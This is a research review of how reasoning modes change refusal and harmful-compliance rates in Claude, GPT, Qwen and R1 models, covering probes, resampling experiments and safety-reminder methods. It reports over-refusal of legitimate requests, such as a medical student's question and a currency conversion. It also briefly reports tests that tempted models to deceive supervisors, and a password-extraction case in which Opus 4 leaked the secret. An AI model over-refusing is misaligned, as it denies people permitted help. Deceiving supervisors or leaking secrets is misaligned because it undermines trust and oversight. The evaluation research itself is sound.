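On this test, thinking no longer made every model safer. Haiku 4.5's rate of harmful responses nearly doubled, from 0.95% of harmful requests by default to 1.81% with thinking on. Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 0.09 percentage points, about as much as chance alone could produce. Both Opus models improved slightly.

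Thinking reduced over-refusal in all four models, and by more than half in Sonnet 4.5. The Opus models therefore improved on both measures. Sonnet 4.5 also seems to have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since it answered thousands more harmless questions with almost no increase in harmful responses.

Haiku 4.5 behaved more like Qwen3-8B, in that thinking made it more willing to answer both harmful and harmless prompts. If Anthropic ran each prompt once in each mode, Haiku 4.5 gave about 600 more harmful responses to 70,000 harmful prompts with thinking on, and mistakenly refused about 1,600 fewer of 70,000 harmless ones.

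One of Anthropic's examples helps explain the high refusal rates. A medical student described an upcoming presentation at length, then asked which symptoms suggest that an emergency patient has been exposed to chemicals. Sonnet 4.5 declined, partly because the long introduction seemed designed to make the request look legitimate, but Opus 4.6 answered. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat elaborate context as a warning sign, while Opus 4.6 focuses on the information requested.

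Reasoning may help Sonnet 4.5 separate a question from the story around it, as Opus 4.6 already does. This could be harmful when the story is the only clue to a bad purpose, which might be what happened with Haiku 4.5. This explanation is a guess, because Anthropic drew its conclusion by comparing different models rather than the same model with thinking on and off.

### What the error margins cover

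With scores this close to 100%, small differences can look like noise. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the margin of error is about

*z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *z* depends on how much confidence is wanted. Haiku 4.5 gave harmful responses to 1.81% of 70,000 prompts with thinking on. A *z* of 1.64, which corresponds to 90% confidence, gives a margin of 0.08 points, the same as the published one. Haiku 4.5's change of 0.86 points is about ten times as large, so it is very unlikely to be a chance result on this set of prompts. The 0.14-point gain for Opus 4.6 is also larger than chance would normally produce, though not by nearly as much.

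The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but Anthropic made several versions of each one by changing its style, so one misjudged request could count as several failures. The true margins are probably wider than the published ones. This could matter for the small gains in the Opus models, though it matters little for the large fall in Sonnet 4.5's over-refusal.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Averaged over both modes, Opus 4.5 scored 99.28% on the harder harmful requests and Opus 4.6 scored 99.18%. Anthropic found this gap statistically significant, but its staff read the responses and saw no meaningful difference in safety. Thinking raised the two models' scores by 0.29 and 0.14 points, which is not much larger than that gap.

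### How hard was the harder test?

The reworded harmful prompts were only slightly harder than the standard ones. Anthropic reports standard results for each language, with both modes combined, so the English figures can be compared with those from the harder test.

| Model | Harmless responses, standard prompts in English | Harmless responses, harder prompts | Harmless requests refused, standard prompts in English | Harmless requests refused, harder prompts |
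|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.11 | 99.18 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.48 | 99.28 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60 | 98.40 | 0.04 | 8.50 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.00 | 98.62 | 0.04 | 6.01 |

No model's score on the harmful requests fell by more than 0.4 points, and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the harder ones. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did much worse on the harmless requests, going from refusing almost none to refusing 8.5% and 6.0%, respectively.

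This limits the comparison with open models. As in Si and colleagues' test, nearly all the harmful requests were recognisable as harmful, so the Claude results may reflect an easier test more than better reasoning. To find out, researchers would have to give Claude models Ri and colleagues' hard requests with thinking on and off.

The standard results by mode also combine seven languages, while the harder test was in English only. Haiku 4.5 may have done worse with thinking on the harder test because the requests were disguised, or because thinking helps it mainly in other languages and never helped much in English. It isn't possible to tell which from the published figures, because the results by language don't separate the two modes.

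Anthropic also uses the standard test to find and correct problems during training. Early in Opus 4.6's training, the company noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless prompts that contained images, and it reduced these refusals before release. A developer who tests both modes in this way can correct whichever one does worse. The small gap between the modes is then partly a result of these corrections, so it is weak evidence of how reasoning would affect a model trained without them.

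### The same 200 requests to Claude, GPT and Qwen

In a much smaller comparison in May 2026, outside researchers Li and colleagues gave the same 200 harmful prompts to Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models, with reasoning on and off. They took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response complied fully, partially or not at all, and labelled the reason that each non-compliant response gave. A response that said only something like "I can't help with that" was an unexplained refusal.

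| Model | Non-compliant, reasoning off | Non-compliant, reasoning on | Unexplained refusals, off | Unexplained refusals, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 170 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 177 | 16 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 136 | 134 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 126 | 123 | 23 | 11 |

The largest change in non-compliance was 1.5 percentage points, or three of 200 responses, for Qwen3-32B. The judge failed to classify three of that model's responses with reasoning off and one with reasoning on, so these missing classifications could account for much of the change. The judge's labels matched human labels on 95 of 100 responses in a check. At that rate, it would mislabel about ten in every 200, though many of those errors would probably be the same in both modes.

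Li and colleagues' test does not rule out a small effect of reasoning on these models, but it makes a very large one unlikely, such as the 44-point change that removing the trace produced in R1-70B. For Opus 4.6, the formula above gives a margin of about 4 points on each rate. The largest gain on harmful requests in Anthropic's tests of the four newer models was 1.16 points, which would be about two responses in 200, too few for Li and colleagues' test to detect.

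The results for individual types of harm vary more, but each type has very few prompts. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6's non-compliance fell from 90% to 70% on prompts about elections, a change of two responses, and rose from 92% to 100% on prompts about defamation, a change of one. On the ten prompts about weapons of mass harm, Qwen3-8B's non-compliance fell from 70% to 38% while Qwen3-32B's rose from 57% to 67%, though the judge did not classify all of the responses.

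Reasoning changed how Qwen3-32B refused more than how often it refused. Unexplained refusals fell from 18.3% of its refusals to 8.9%, and refusals on ethical grounds rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. It also suggested better alternatives to the user more often. The drop in unexplained refusals makes sense, because a model that has just written out why a request is harmful can give that explanation when it refuses. But GPT-5.3's unexplained refusals rose from 9.1% to 14.7%, and Qwen3-8B didn't change.

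Some of these changes are probably noise, because switching the mode changed the style of refusals no more, on average, than asking again did. Li and colleagues measured 13 features of each refusal, such as apologies and offers of other help, and found that the rates differed by 2.0 points on average between the two modes. When they collected answers to 138 of the prompts again in August, from 13 of the 16 models in their main study, the rates differed by about 3.0 points from those in May.

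In each mode, a safety filter blocked six of Opus 4.6's 200 responses before they reached the judge. Li and colleagues did not count these as non-compliance by the model, though a user would have received no help in those cases.

### OpenAI's tests of Claude in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, usually with thinking on and sometimes with it off. It reported that Claude models did better with thinking off in one test of resistance to manipulation.

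That result has little to do with harmful content. The model had to act as a mathematics tutor and guide a student towards a solution without giving the answer, while the student tried to talk it into doing so. In the detailed results, Sonnet 4 without thinking did far better than Opus 4 with thinking. Those are two different models, so the thinking setting alone can't explain the gap.

Another of OpenAI's tests did concern harmful content, using 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 adversarial variations. The reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) generally resisted well, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason first, resisted less well. This test again compared different models.

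The test is more useful as evidence about automatic judges. The Claude models at first seemed somewhat weaker than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of this gap came from the judge, which often marked a response as harmful when the model had declined indirectly or steered the user towards something acceptable. Anthropic's results also depend on an automatic judge. If thinking makes refusals more or less direct, the judge could account for some of a one-point difference between modes.

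OpenAI compared Opus 4 with thinking on and off in 13 simulated tasks designed to tempt a model into deceiving its supervisors, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible job. Opus 4 did worse with thinking on, but there was no consistent relation between reasoning and deception across all the models. The result is only loosely relevant to refusals, because deceiving a supervisor is a different failure from answering a harmful request.

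A trace from the same exercise shows that a model can reach the right decision in its reasoning and still fail in its answer. Opus 4 had been told to keep a password secret. It recognised an attempt to extract the password and concluded that it should not reveal it, but then quoted the password while explaining what the user had not typed.

### Separate "Thinking" models and missing switches

With OpenAI's recent models, it is harder to tell whether two modes belong to one model. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as "a unified system of models". Some of its later models have "Instant" or "Thinking" in their names, and the OpenAI system card scores in thezvi's commentary *GPT 5.5* are for GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.4-Thinking. If an Instant model and a Thinking model were trained differently, a difference in their refusal rates is no better evidence of reasoning's effect than a difference between o1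 and GPT-4o.

In one of the refusal study's four comparisons, it is unclear whether the responses with and without reasoning came from the same weights. Li and colleagues treat GPT-5.3 as a single model that can run either way, but they cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Instant. They also can't easily repeat the test, because the service they used to access GPT-5.3 had stopped offering it by August, three months after they collected the responses.

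Users may no longer be able to turn thinking off in the newest Claude models. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026), a guide for programmers, Claude Opus 5 accepted an instruction to turn thinking off, but Opus 5.5 returns an error. If so, nobody using Opus 5.5 through the public service could run the comparison that Anthropic made for eight earlier models.

Summary results for these models compare each model with an earlier one, not thinking on with thinking off. Anthropic found Opus 5 about as safe as Opus 4.8, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. According to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model gave a slightly smaller share of harmless responses than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances, and it rarely over-refused.

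Researchers could still vary how much a model reasons. Claude models have an effort setting, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* includes advice on adjusting it. Comparing low effort with high effort would test whether more reasoning changes refusals, but it would not show how the model behaves without reasoning. In the adaptive mode that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.6, the model reasons more or less depending on the task, and at lower effort it can be more selective about when it reasons at all. Suppose it answers obvious requests at once and reasons only about doubtful ones. The responses with a reasoning trace would then contain more mistakes, even if reasoning had prevented some, because those requests were harder. A fair comparison would include every response at each effort level, with or without a trace.

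## Where in the reasoning the refusal is decided

Switching a model's thinking on and off shows whether reasoning changes how often it refuses, but not how. The outcome might be determined during the reasoning trace, or it might be determined before the trace begins and then justified in it. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers rerun models from chosen points in a trace and examine their internal activations. This requires full access to the model, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, most of them small.

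### Fixing a trace and sampling the answer again

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can produce different reasoning traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues used this variation to study four models (R1-7B, R1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). They took 2,446 harmful and borderline requests, sampled five traces for each, and then sampled five answers from each trace. A judge given only the request and the answer scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and specific help).

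Variation in the scores was measured by their standard deviation, which is 0 when all the scores are equal and 0.5 when half are 0 and half are 1. If the outcome is determined before the model starts to reason, answers from one reasoning trace should vary as much as answers from different traces, but if the trace determines it, answers that share a trace should agree.

| Model | Average score | Spread across all answers to a request | Average spread within one trace |
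|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the spread by about half in the two R1 models, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. Part of this reduction comes from averaging. Suppose the trace has no influence and one answer out of 25 happens to be harmful. The spread across all 25 is then 0.20, but the average spread within a trace is 0.08, because four of the five traces have no harmful answer. This effect could explain some of the reduction in the first three models, but it is too small to explain the reduction in GPT-OSS-20B.

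For some requests, the outcome isn't fixed before the model starts reasoning. R1-8B wrote five reasoning traces for one such request, and ten answers were sampled from each. Three of the traces led to a refusal in all ten answers, and the other two led to full compliance in all ten. The model's internal state was the same before each trace because the request was the same, so the difference must have come from the words it happened to write in the trace.

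The test is less informative about requests that a model always refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could decide during the trace every time and still reach the same outcome.

### When the first sentence settles the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the trace where the outcome is settled. They chose requests for which different traces led to opposite outcomes, and cut each trace after its first sentence, its second and so on. From each cut, they let the model finish the reasoning and answer ten times. In R1-8B, the outcome often stopped varying after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it settled gradually over the whole trace.

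First sentences with almost the same meaning could have opposite effects. On a request about identity theft, R1-8B always complied when its reasoning began by treating the task as a problem to work out, and always refused when it began by noting that someone was asking for this. But another opening of the first kind led mostly to refusals, so the distinction is not a reliable rule. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in R1-7B. Both models may have learned the same associations from the full R1, but nobody has tested the sentences on that model.

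This resembles the opening-words explanation of the GPT-3 results, except that the opening words are those of the trace, not the answer. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from R1-7B and R1-8B. Both models begin most responses to harmful requests with a word such as "Okay", even when they go on to refuse. When the researchers made the trace begin with a single safety-related word instead, the rate of harmful responses on StrongReject fell from 49.2% to 20.1% for R1-7B and from 37.4% to 4.5% for R1-8B. They changed nothing else, so the opening word must have caused the fall.

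We don't know how often the first sentence of the trace decides whether a model refuses in ordinary use, because Yamaguchi and colleagues examined 32 requests for each model, chosen because the outcome depended entirely on the trace. The contrast between R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to interpret because the models differ in size and training. The researchers suggest that a model trained to imitate another model's traces may learn the form of deliberation without its full function. The two models' safety training also differs. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, OpenAI used deliberative alignment on GPT-OSS-20B, as it had on o1. This supports the hypothesis that thinking makes the model more cautious because it learned to reason about safety rules.

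### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning starts

Ri and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in their four models. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, which it uses to choose the next token. Ri and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the internal state at the first token of the trace whether the final answer would be a refusal. They tested the probes on responses left out of the training.

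The results are reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen response that ended in refusal than to a randomly chosen one that ended in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For example, if a probe scores three refusals 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two compliant responses 0.6 and 0.2, it scores the refusal higher in five of the six possible pairs, so its AUROC is 0.83.

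The probes predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A classifier given only the first word of the trace did little better than guessing, so the information was in the model's internal state, not the visible text. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end. Much about the outcome can therefore be predicted before any visible reasoning.

The reasoning could still matter, since the probes' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of refusals and the share of compliant responses they classified correctly) was between 76% and 88%. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained similar probes on questions unrelated to safety. Those probes had an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher in all five models for spotting anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where a chain of thought helped the models most. Refusals seem to fall between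 these two tasks in how predictable they are, although comparisons across such different tasks are rough.

A probe also cannot show what the model uses the information for. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a case in which a probe could not predict a model's final answer sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it, but could usually do so one token before. So an answer may be predictable only because the model is about to write it. In Ri and colleagues' test, the model still had to write a whole reasoning trace before its answer. No one has tested this, but the probe may instead have detected what kind of first sentence the model was about to write, and in a model like R1-8B that sentence could determine the rest of the response.

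### How a predictable outcome can depend on the trace

Ri and colleagues' probes separate one request from another, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compared different traces for the same request, so both studies can be right. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model receives 100 requests. It refuses 30 and fulfils another 30 whatever it writes in its trace. For the remaining 40, the outcome depends only on the trace, and half end in refusal. The best possible probe would give these 40 a middling score. Its AUROC would be 0.92 and its balanced accuracy 80%, both within the ranges that Ri and colleagues found, even though the trace determined 40 of the 100 outcomes.

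The real share is probably smaller for the two models that both groups tested. On Yamaguchi and colleagues' requests, Qwen3-8B's average spread of 0.105 means at most about a fifth of the requests could have been evenly split between refusal and full compliance. The limit for GPT-OSS-20B is about a tenth. Ri and colleagues used harder requests, so more of them may have been undecided.

Even when an outcome is nearly certain from the start, the reasoning trace may still cause it, just as the moves decide a chess game even when the players' ratings predict the winner. To find out whether the trace or an early internal state causes the outcome, researchers have to change one of them and see whether the outcome changes.

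*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied a different decision, whether a model should call an outside software tool. Probes of the model's internal state could often predict the choice before the reasoning began. When the researchers altered that state, the choice changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. An early state can therefore help cause a decision as well as predict it. The written reasoning may still have an effect, because altering the state may have worked partly by changing what the model wrote.

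### Later reasoning and changes of mind

Ri and colleagues also studied what happens after the start. They cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, sampled eight answers from each cut trace, and measured the disagreement between them as

4*q*(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the share of refusals. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they are evenly split. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace, and it fell further as more of the trace was kept. Ri and colleagues conclude that outcomes rarely change after that point.

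However, the measure shows only whether the model answers consistently from a given point in the trace, not whether it would give the same answer from a later point. If all eight answers were refusals at 20% of the trace and all eight complied at 60%, the measure would be 0 both times. The result is also compatible with the trace deciding the outcome within its first fifth, since a fifth of a long trace can be several paragraphs and R1-8B often needed only one sentence.

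Ri and colleagues ran a more direct test by examining points where a trace appeared to switch between refusal and compliance. They sampled four traces for each of 500 requests and had three large language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched at least once. For each switch, they sampled 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the switch and 100 from the trace as it stood after.

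| Model | Switches per trace | Switches per trace with a measurable effect | Share with a measurable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no measurable effect on the outcome. About three-quarters came when the outcome was already nearly settled, with at least 95% of the answers going the same way. The switches that did have an effect moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time. So genuine reconsideration happens in only a small minority of traces. GPT-OSS-20B switched sides least often, but its switches were the most likely to affect the outcome, which fits the gradual way its outcomes settled in Yamaguchi and colleagues' test.

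A sentence with no measurable effect may still influence whether the model refuses. With 100 answers on each side, the test would usually miss a shift from 50% to 60% refusals. It also detects only switches, so it would miss a sentence that kept the model on a course it would otherwise have left.

Studies of mathematics and general knowledge questions disagree about whether backtracking in a trace reflects a real change in the model's answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that backtracking occurred almost only in responses where probes showed a large shift in the expected answer. But in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "but" were about equally common before and after the answer was settled. A single "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the answer is still undecided.

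### How a trace holds a refusal in place

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, an ICML paper, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how a reasoning trace affects refusal once the model has written it. They took 100 harmful requests that R1-8B normally refuses and altered the model's internal state to favour compliance. The model then complied with 39% of the requests with its original trace and 70% without any trace, so the original trace had helped to maintain the refusal.

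When the model wrote a new trace with its internal state altered, it complied with 94% of requests. With that new trace but an unaltered state, it complied with 48%. The trace and the internal state therefore each partly determine whether the model refuses. This is stronger evidence of causation than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the trace and the state separately. But they used only one model and did not test which sentences in a trace affected compliance.

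This seems to conflict with the earlier tests of R1-8B, in which removing the trace made the model much safer. The results probably differ because the requests did. Yang, Meier and colleagues used only requests that the model refuses after reasoning, so the traces they removed had ended in refusals. In the earlier tests, many of the traces contained or led to harmful content. A trace seems to strengthen whichever outcome it already leads towards. Its length may also matter, since the paper cites earlier work which found that very long reasoning about harmless matters weakens the internal refusal signal.

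Yan and colleagues examined the opposite case, a model with an empty trace. They first confirmed on HEx-PHI that thinking made Qwen3 models less safe, raising the rate of harmful responses from 15.4% to 22.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 7.6% to 23.1% for Qwen3-32B. They then found that Qwen3-4B's internal states for harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart with thinking on or off. The states that preceded refusal and compliance were easy to tell apart with thinking off, especially at the empty trace, but overlapped inside a real trace.

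Part of the explanation lies in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses at each step. With thinking off, some heads drew heavily on the empty trace as the model began its answer. Interfering with these heads weakened the refusal signal more than interfering with randomly chosen ones did, so the empty trace seems to help trigger refusals in this model. If the same is true of the R1 models, it would help explain why R1-70B with an empty trace refused far more adversarial requests than the chat model it came from did. But this is a guess, because Yan and colleagues analysed the heads only in Qwen3 models.

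The overlap that Yan and colleagues found inside a real trace may come from averaging over many tokens. Ri and colleagues looked at each position separately and found that refusals and compliance were far apart at the first token, closer together in the middle and far apart again at the end. An average over the whole trace mostly reflects the middle, so the overlap doesn't mean that the model had lost information about the outcome.

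### Recognising harm without refusing

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) place the crucial moment at the very end of the reasoning trace. They used a probe to track what they call refusal intention token by token. In models with poor safety records, including some of the smaller R1 models, the probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the trace and then dropped abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and a thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

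The probe may have measured something other than refusal, so this result may still be compatible with an early decision. Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. A probe trained this way can score well by detecting that a request is harmful, whether or not the model is going to refuse it. Ri and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing their probes on harmful requests alone, where only some responses were refusals. The high score through most of the trace may therefore mean that the model had detected the harm but was not going to refuse.

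Other studies support the distinction between detecting harm and refusing. In a small test of a medical model, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found internal signs of concern about safety both for the six harmful requests the model fulfilled and for the 14 it refused. Signs of refusal were mostly absent while the model processed the request and appeared only as it wrote its response. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that harmfulness and refusal are nearly independent signals inside a GPT-OSS model. It also found that, of the four models it compared, some commit to a refusal early and some in a way that remains reversible. There may be no single point at which all reasoning models decide whether to refuse.

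### Sentences that come before compliance

For *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,018 harmful or partly harmful reasoning traces from OpenThinker-7B, R1-8B, R1-32B and QwQ-32B, and sorted the 56,931 sentences in them into 16 types. Human annotators labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set, using some of the human-labelled sentences as examples.

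Some types of sentence help lead the model to comply. The model may note that it should refuse but continue anyway, recast the request as permissible, or assume that the user has an innocent motive. Other types carry out the task, for example by breaking it into steps or supplying technical details. Sentences that give reasons against complying, such as a risk or a law, made up only 8.5% of the total.

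Kakkar and colleagues then found the first sentence in each trace that began to carry out the harmful task, and examined the five sentences on either side. In about 70% of the traces that reached this point, the five sentences before it contained neither a safety concern nor a justification. Justifications and similar steps appeared before this point in about 25% of traces from R1-8B and 16% from OpenThinker-7B.

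This fits the idea that reasoning often makes models less safe by turning them towards how to do a task. It can also be reconciled with Mao and colleagues' finding that nearly all of the full R1's failures followed a trace that had identified the harm. They considered the whole trace, whereas the five-sentence window would miss a warning six sentences before the harmful content. The traces in *HarmThoughts* average 56 sentences, so a warning could easily appear outside the window.

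The dataset can't show which sentences lead to compliance, because it contains no traces that were free of harm. Models may also start on a task without justifying it in traces that end well. Some labels also depend on what follows the sentence. A statement that an activity is illegal is labeled as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, and as an empty disclaimer if harmful content follows.

People have difficulty predicting from a model's reasoning trace whether its answer will be safe. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, asked seven computer science graduate students to try. A probe trained on 100 examples of the model's internal states did better than both the students and GPT-4.1. Students who had seen labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up misleading cues such as trace length.

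## Instructions to reason about safety

If the first words of a reasoning trace can determine whether a model refuses, choosing those words might make the model safer. "Let's think step by step" doesn't specify what to reason about, and adding it to requests changed harmful compliance by no more than 3 points in newly safety-trained models. Other researchers have tried to direct the reasoning toward safety, either by inserting a phrase that mentions safety into a finished model's trace or by training the model to reason about safety without a reminder.

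### A safety phrase at the start of the trace

Jeung and colleagues' method, SAFEPATH, starts the trace with "Let's think about safety first" and lets the model continue. In the version that needs no training, the operator inserts the phrase into every trace, whether or not the request is harmful. The table shows how this version affected five R1 models. BeaverTails, like StrongReject, is a set of harmful requests, and lower scores on both mean safer responses. Accuracy is the average over three sets of mathematics and science questions.

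| Model | StrongReject, normal → with phrase | BeaverTails, normal → with phrase | Accuracy, normal → with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 51.9 → 34.6 | 58.1 → 43.1 | 52.2 → 49.5 |
| R1-7B | 49.2 → 14.8 | 41.4 → 22.1 | 65.3 → 64.7 |
| R1-8B | 37.3 → 9.8 | 36.2 → 20.7 | 62.7 → 62.2 |
| R1-14B | 31.7 → 8.3 | 34.0 → 18.2 | 75.6 → 76.1 |
| R1-32B | 19.8 → 7.3 | 32.0 → 16.2 | 74.9 → 74.1 |

An empty reasoning trace made these models even safer, but it lowered their accuracy by 5 to 30 points. The phrase lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, so the models kept most of their ability to reason.

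Jeung and colleagues also trained R1-7B and R1-8B to write the phrase themselves when a request is harmful. They trained the models only on the phrase, not on the rest of the trace, which took less than five minutes. R1-8B's score fell from 36.2 to 7.7 on BeaverTails and from 37.3 to 0 on StrongReject. *ThinkSafe* repeated this training and found almost no effect. R1-8B's rate of harmful responses on StrongReject fell only from 54.0% to 51.4%. *ThinkSafe* adjusted only a small set of added weights, and a few minutes of that may have been too little for the model to learn to write the phrase.

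The wording made a large difference. When Jeung and colleagues trained R1-8B to open with "I think it's a harmful request" instead of SAFEPATH's phrase, its BeaverTails score fell further, to 2.7. But its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, dropped from 90.4% to 47.6%, compared with 84.0% under SAFEPATH's phrase. With an opening that declined to answer for safety reasons, the model refused to convert currencies in a mathematics problem because it "must avoid" giving financial advice. Both of these openings contain a judgment about the request, whereas SAFEPATH's phrase only mentions safety. The comparison included no neutral phrase, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from mentioning safety.

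Jeung and colleagues also compared placing a safety phrase early and late in the trace, without training. The late phrase, "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety", came at the end. StrongReject scores were lower with early placement than with late placement, by 30.4 points for R1-7B and 18.1 points for R1-8B. Judging by the scores in the table, the late phrase left R1-7B at about 45, hardly safer than with no phrase. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of a trace. But the two phrases were worded differently, and a phrase at the very end gives the model little chance to reason about safety before it answers.

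The harmful requests and the mathematics problems are poor tests of over-refusal. A model could solve every mathematics problem and still refuse a harmless request, such as one to explain how to kill a Python process.

### Reminders during the trace

A phrase at the start can't be adjusted to what the model writes later. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) proposed checks at regular intervals instead. The model writes a short passage, then answers a separate question about whether the text so far is harmful. If it answers yes, the software deletes the passage and the model tries again.

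More rounds of checking lowered harmful compliance in both chat models tested. Llama-3.1-8B's average rate across eight kinds of adversarial request was 67% without checks, 36% with one round and 23% with eight. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 48%, 17% and 9%. However, the method works more like a filter than like an instruction to reason, because the earlier questions and verdicts aren't in the model's context when it continues writing.

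SafeRemind, from Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, inserts a reminder only at certain moments. The obvious choice would be moments when the model is uncertain, but SafeRemind waits until it is confident. It measures confidence by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over all the tokens the model could write next. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. SafeRemind computes it at the end of each line and adds a reminder to reconsider whether the request is harmful if *H* is below 0.5. With natural logarithms, that is about the entropy of an 80–20 choice between two tokens.

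Kim and colleagues chose this timing after studying how models question themselves without prompting. Sentences in which a model asked whether a request was harmful were common in traces that led to safe answers and almost absent from the others. Average entropy was 1.30 just before these sentences and 1.47 before other kinds. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has settled on a course and needs a chance to reconsider. The difference is small (*p* = 0.032) and only a correlation, so it only weakly supports that interpretation.

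They compared SafeRemind with reminders in fixed places, using R1-7B. All figures are percentages.

| Place of the reminder | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest questions refused | MATH-500 problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 4.4 | 88.4 |
| Always in the prompt | 86.0 | 29.2 | 63.2 |
| Always in the trace | 100.0 | 31.6 | 79.6 |
| Always in the answer | 99.0 | 23.6 | 74.4 |
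| In the trace at low entropy (SafeRemind) | 90.0 | 19.2 | 86.2 |

SafeRemind preserved mathematical ability best, but it still raised refusals of harmless questions, such as what kind of drug crack is, from about 11 in 250 to 48 in 250. Allowing up to four reminders in a trace instead of one raised the share of safe responses to 97.0% and refusals to 24.4%. Kim and colleagues did not try reminders at random moments, so SafeRemind may have done less damage than a permanent reminder simply because some requests never triggered it.

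When the model instead wrote its own reminder for each request, only 68% of its responses to harmful requests were safe, compared with 90% with the fixed phrases. The model's own reminders tended to be ambiguous, apparently because the harmful request influenced their wording.

### The same methods tested on harder requests

Ri and colleagues applied all three methods to their four models, using their hard sets of 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. Each cell shows the harmful compliance rate followed by the over-refusal rate, both in per cent.

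| Model | No added text or checks | SAFEPATH's phrase, no training | Regular checks | SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 |

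In every model, SAFEPATH's phrase reduced compliance with harmful requests and increased refusals of harmless ones. Qwen3-8B fulfilled about 470 fewer harmful requests and refused about 220 more harmless ones. Olmo-3-7B-Think fulfilled about 1,000 fewer harmful requests and refused about 800 more harmless ones. The models became more cautious with both kinds of request rather than better at telling them apart. With the phrase, Phi-4-Reasoning refused a larger share of the harmless requests (71.9%) than of the harmful ones (68.1%).

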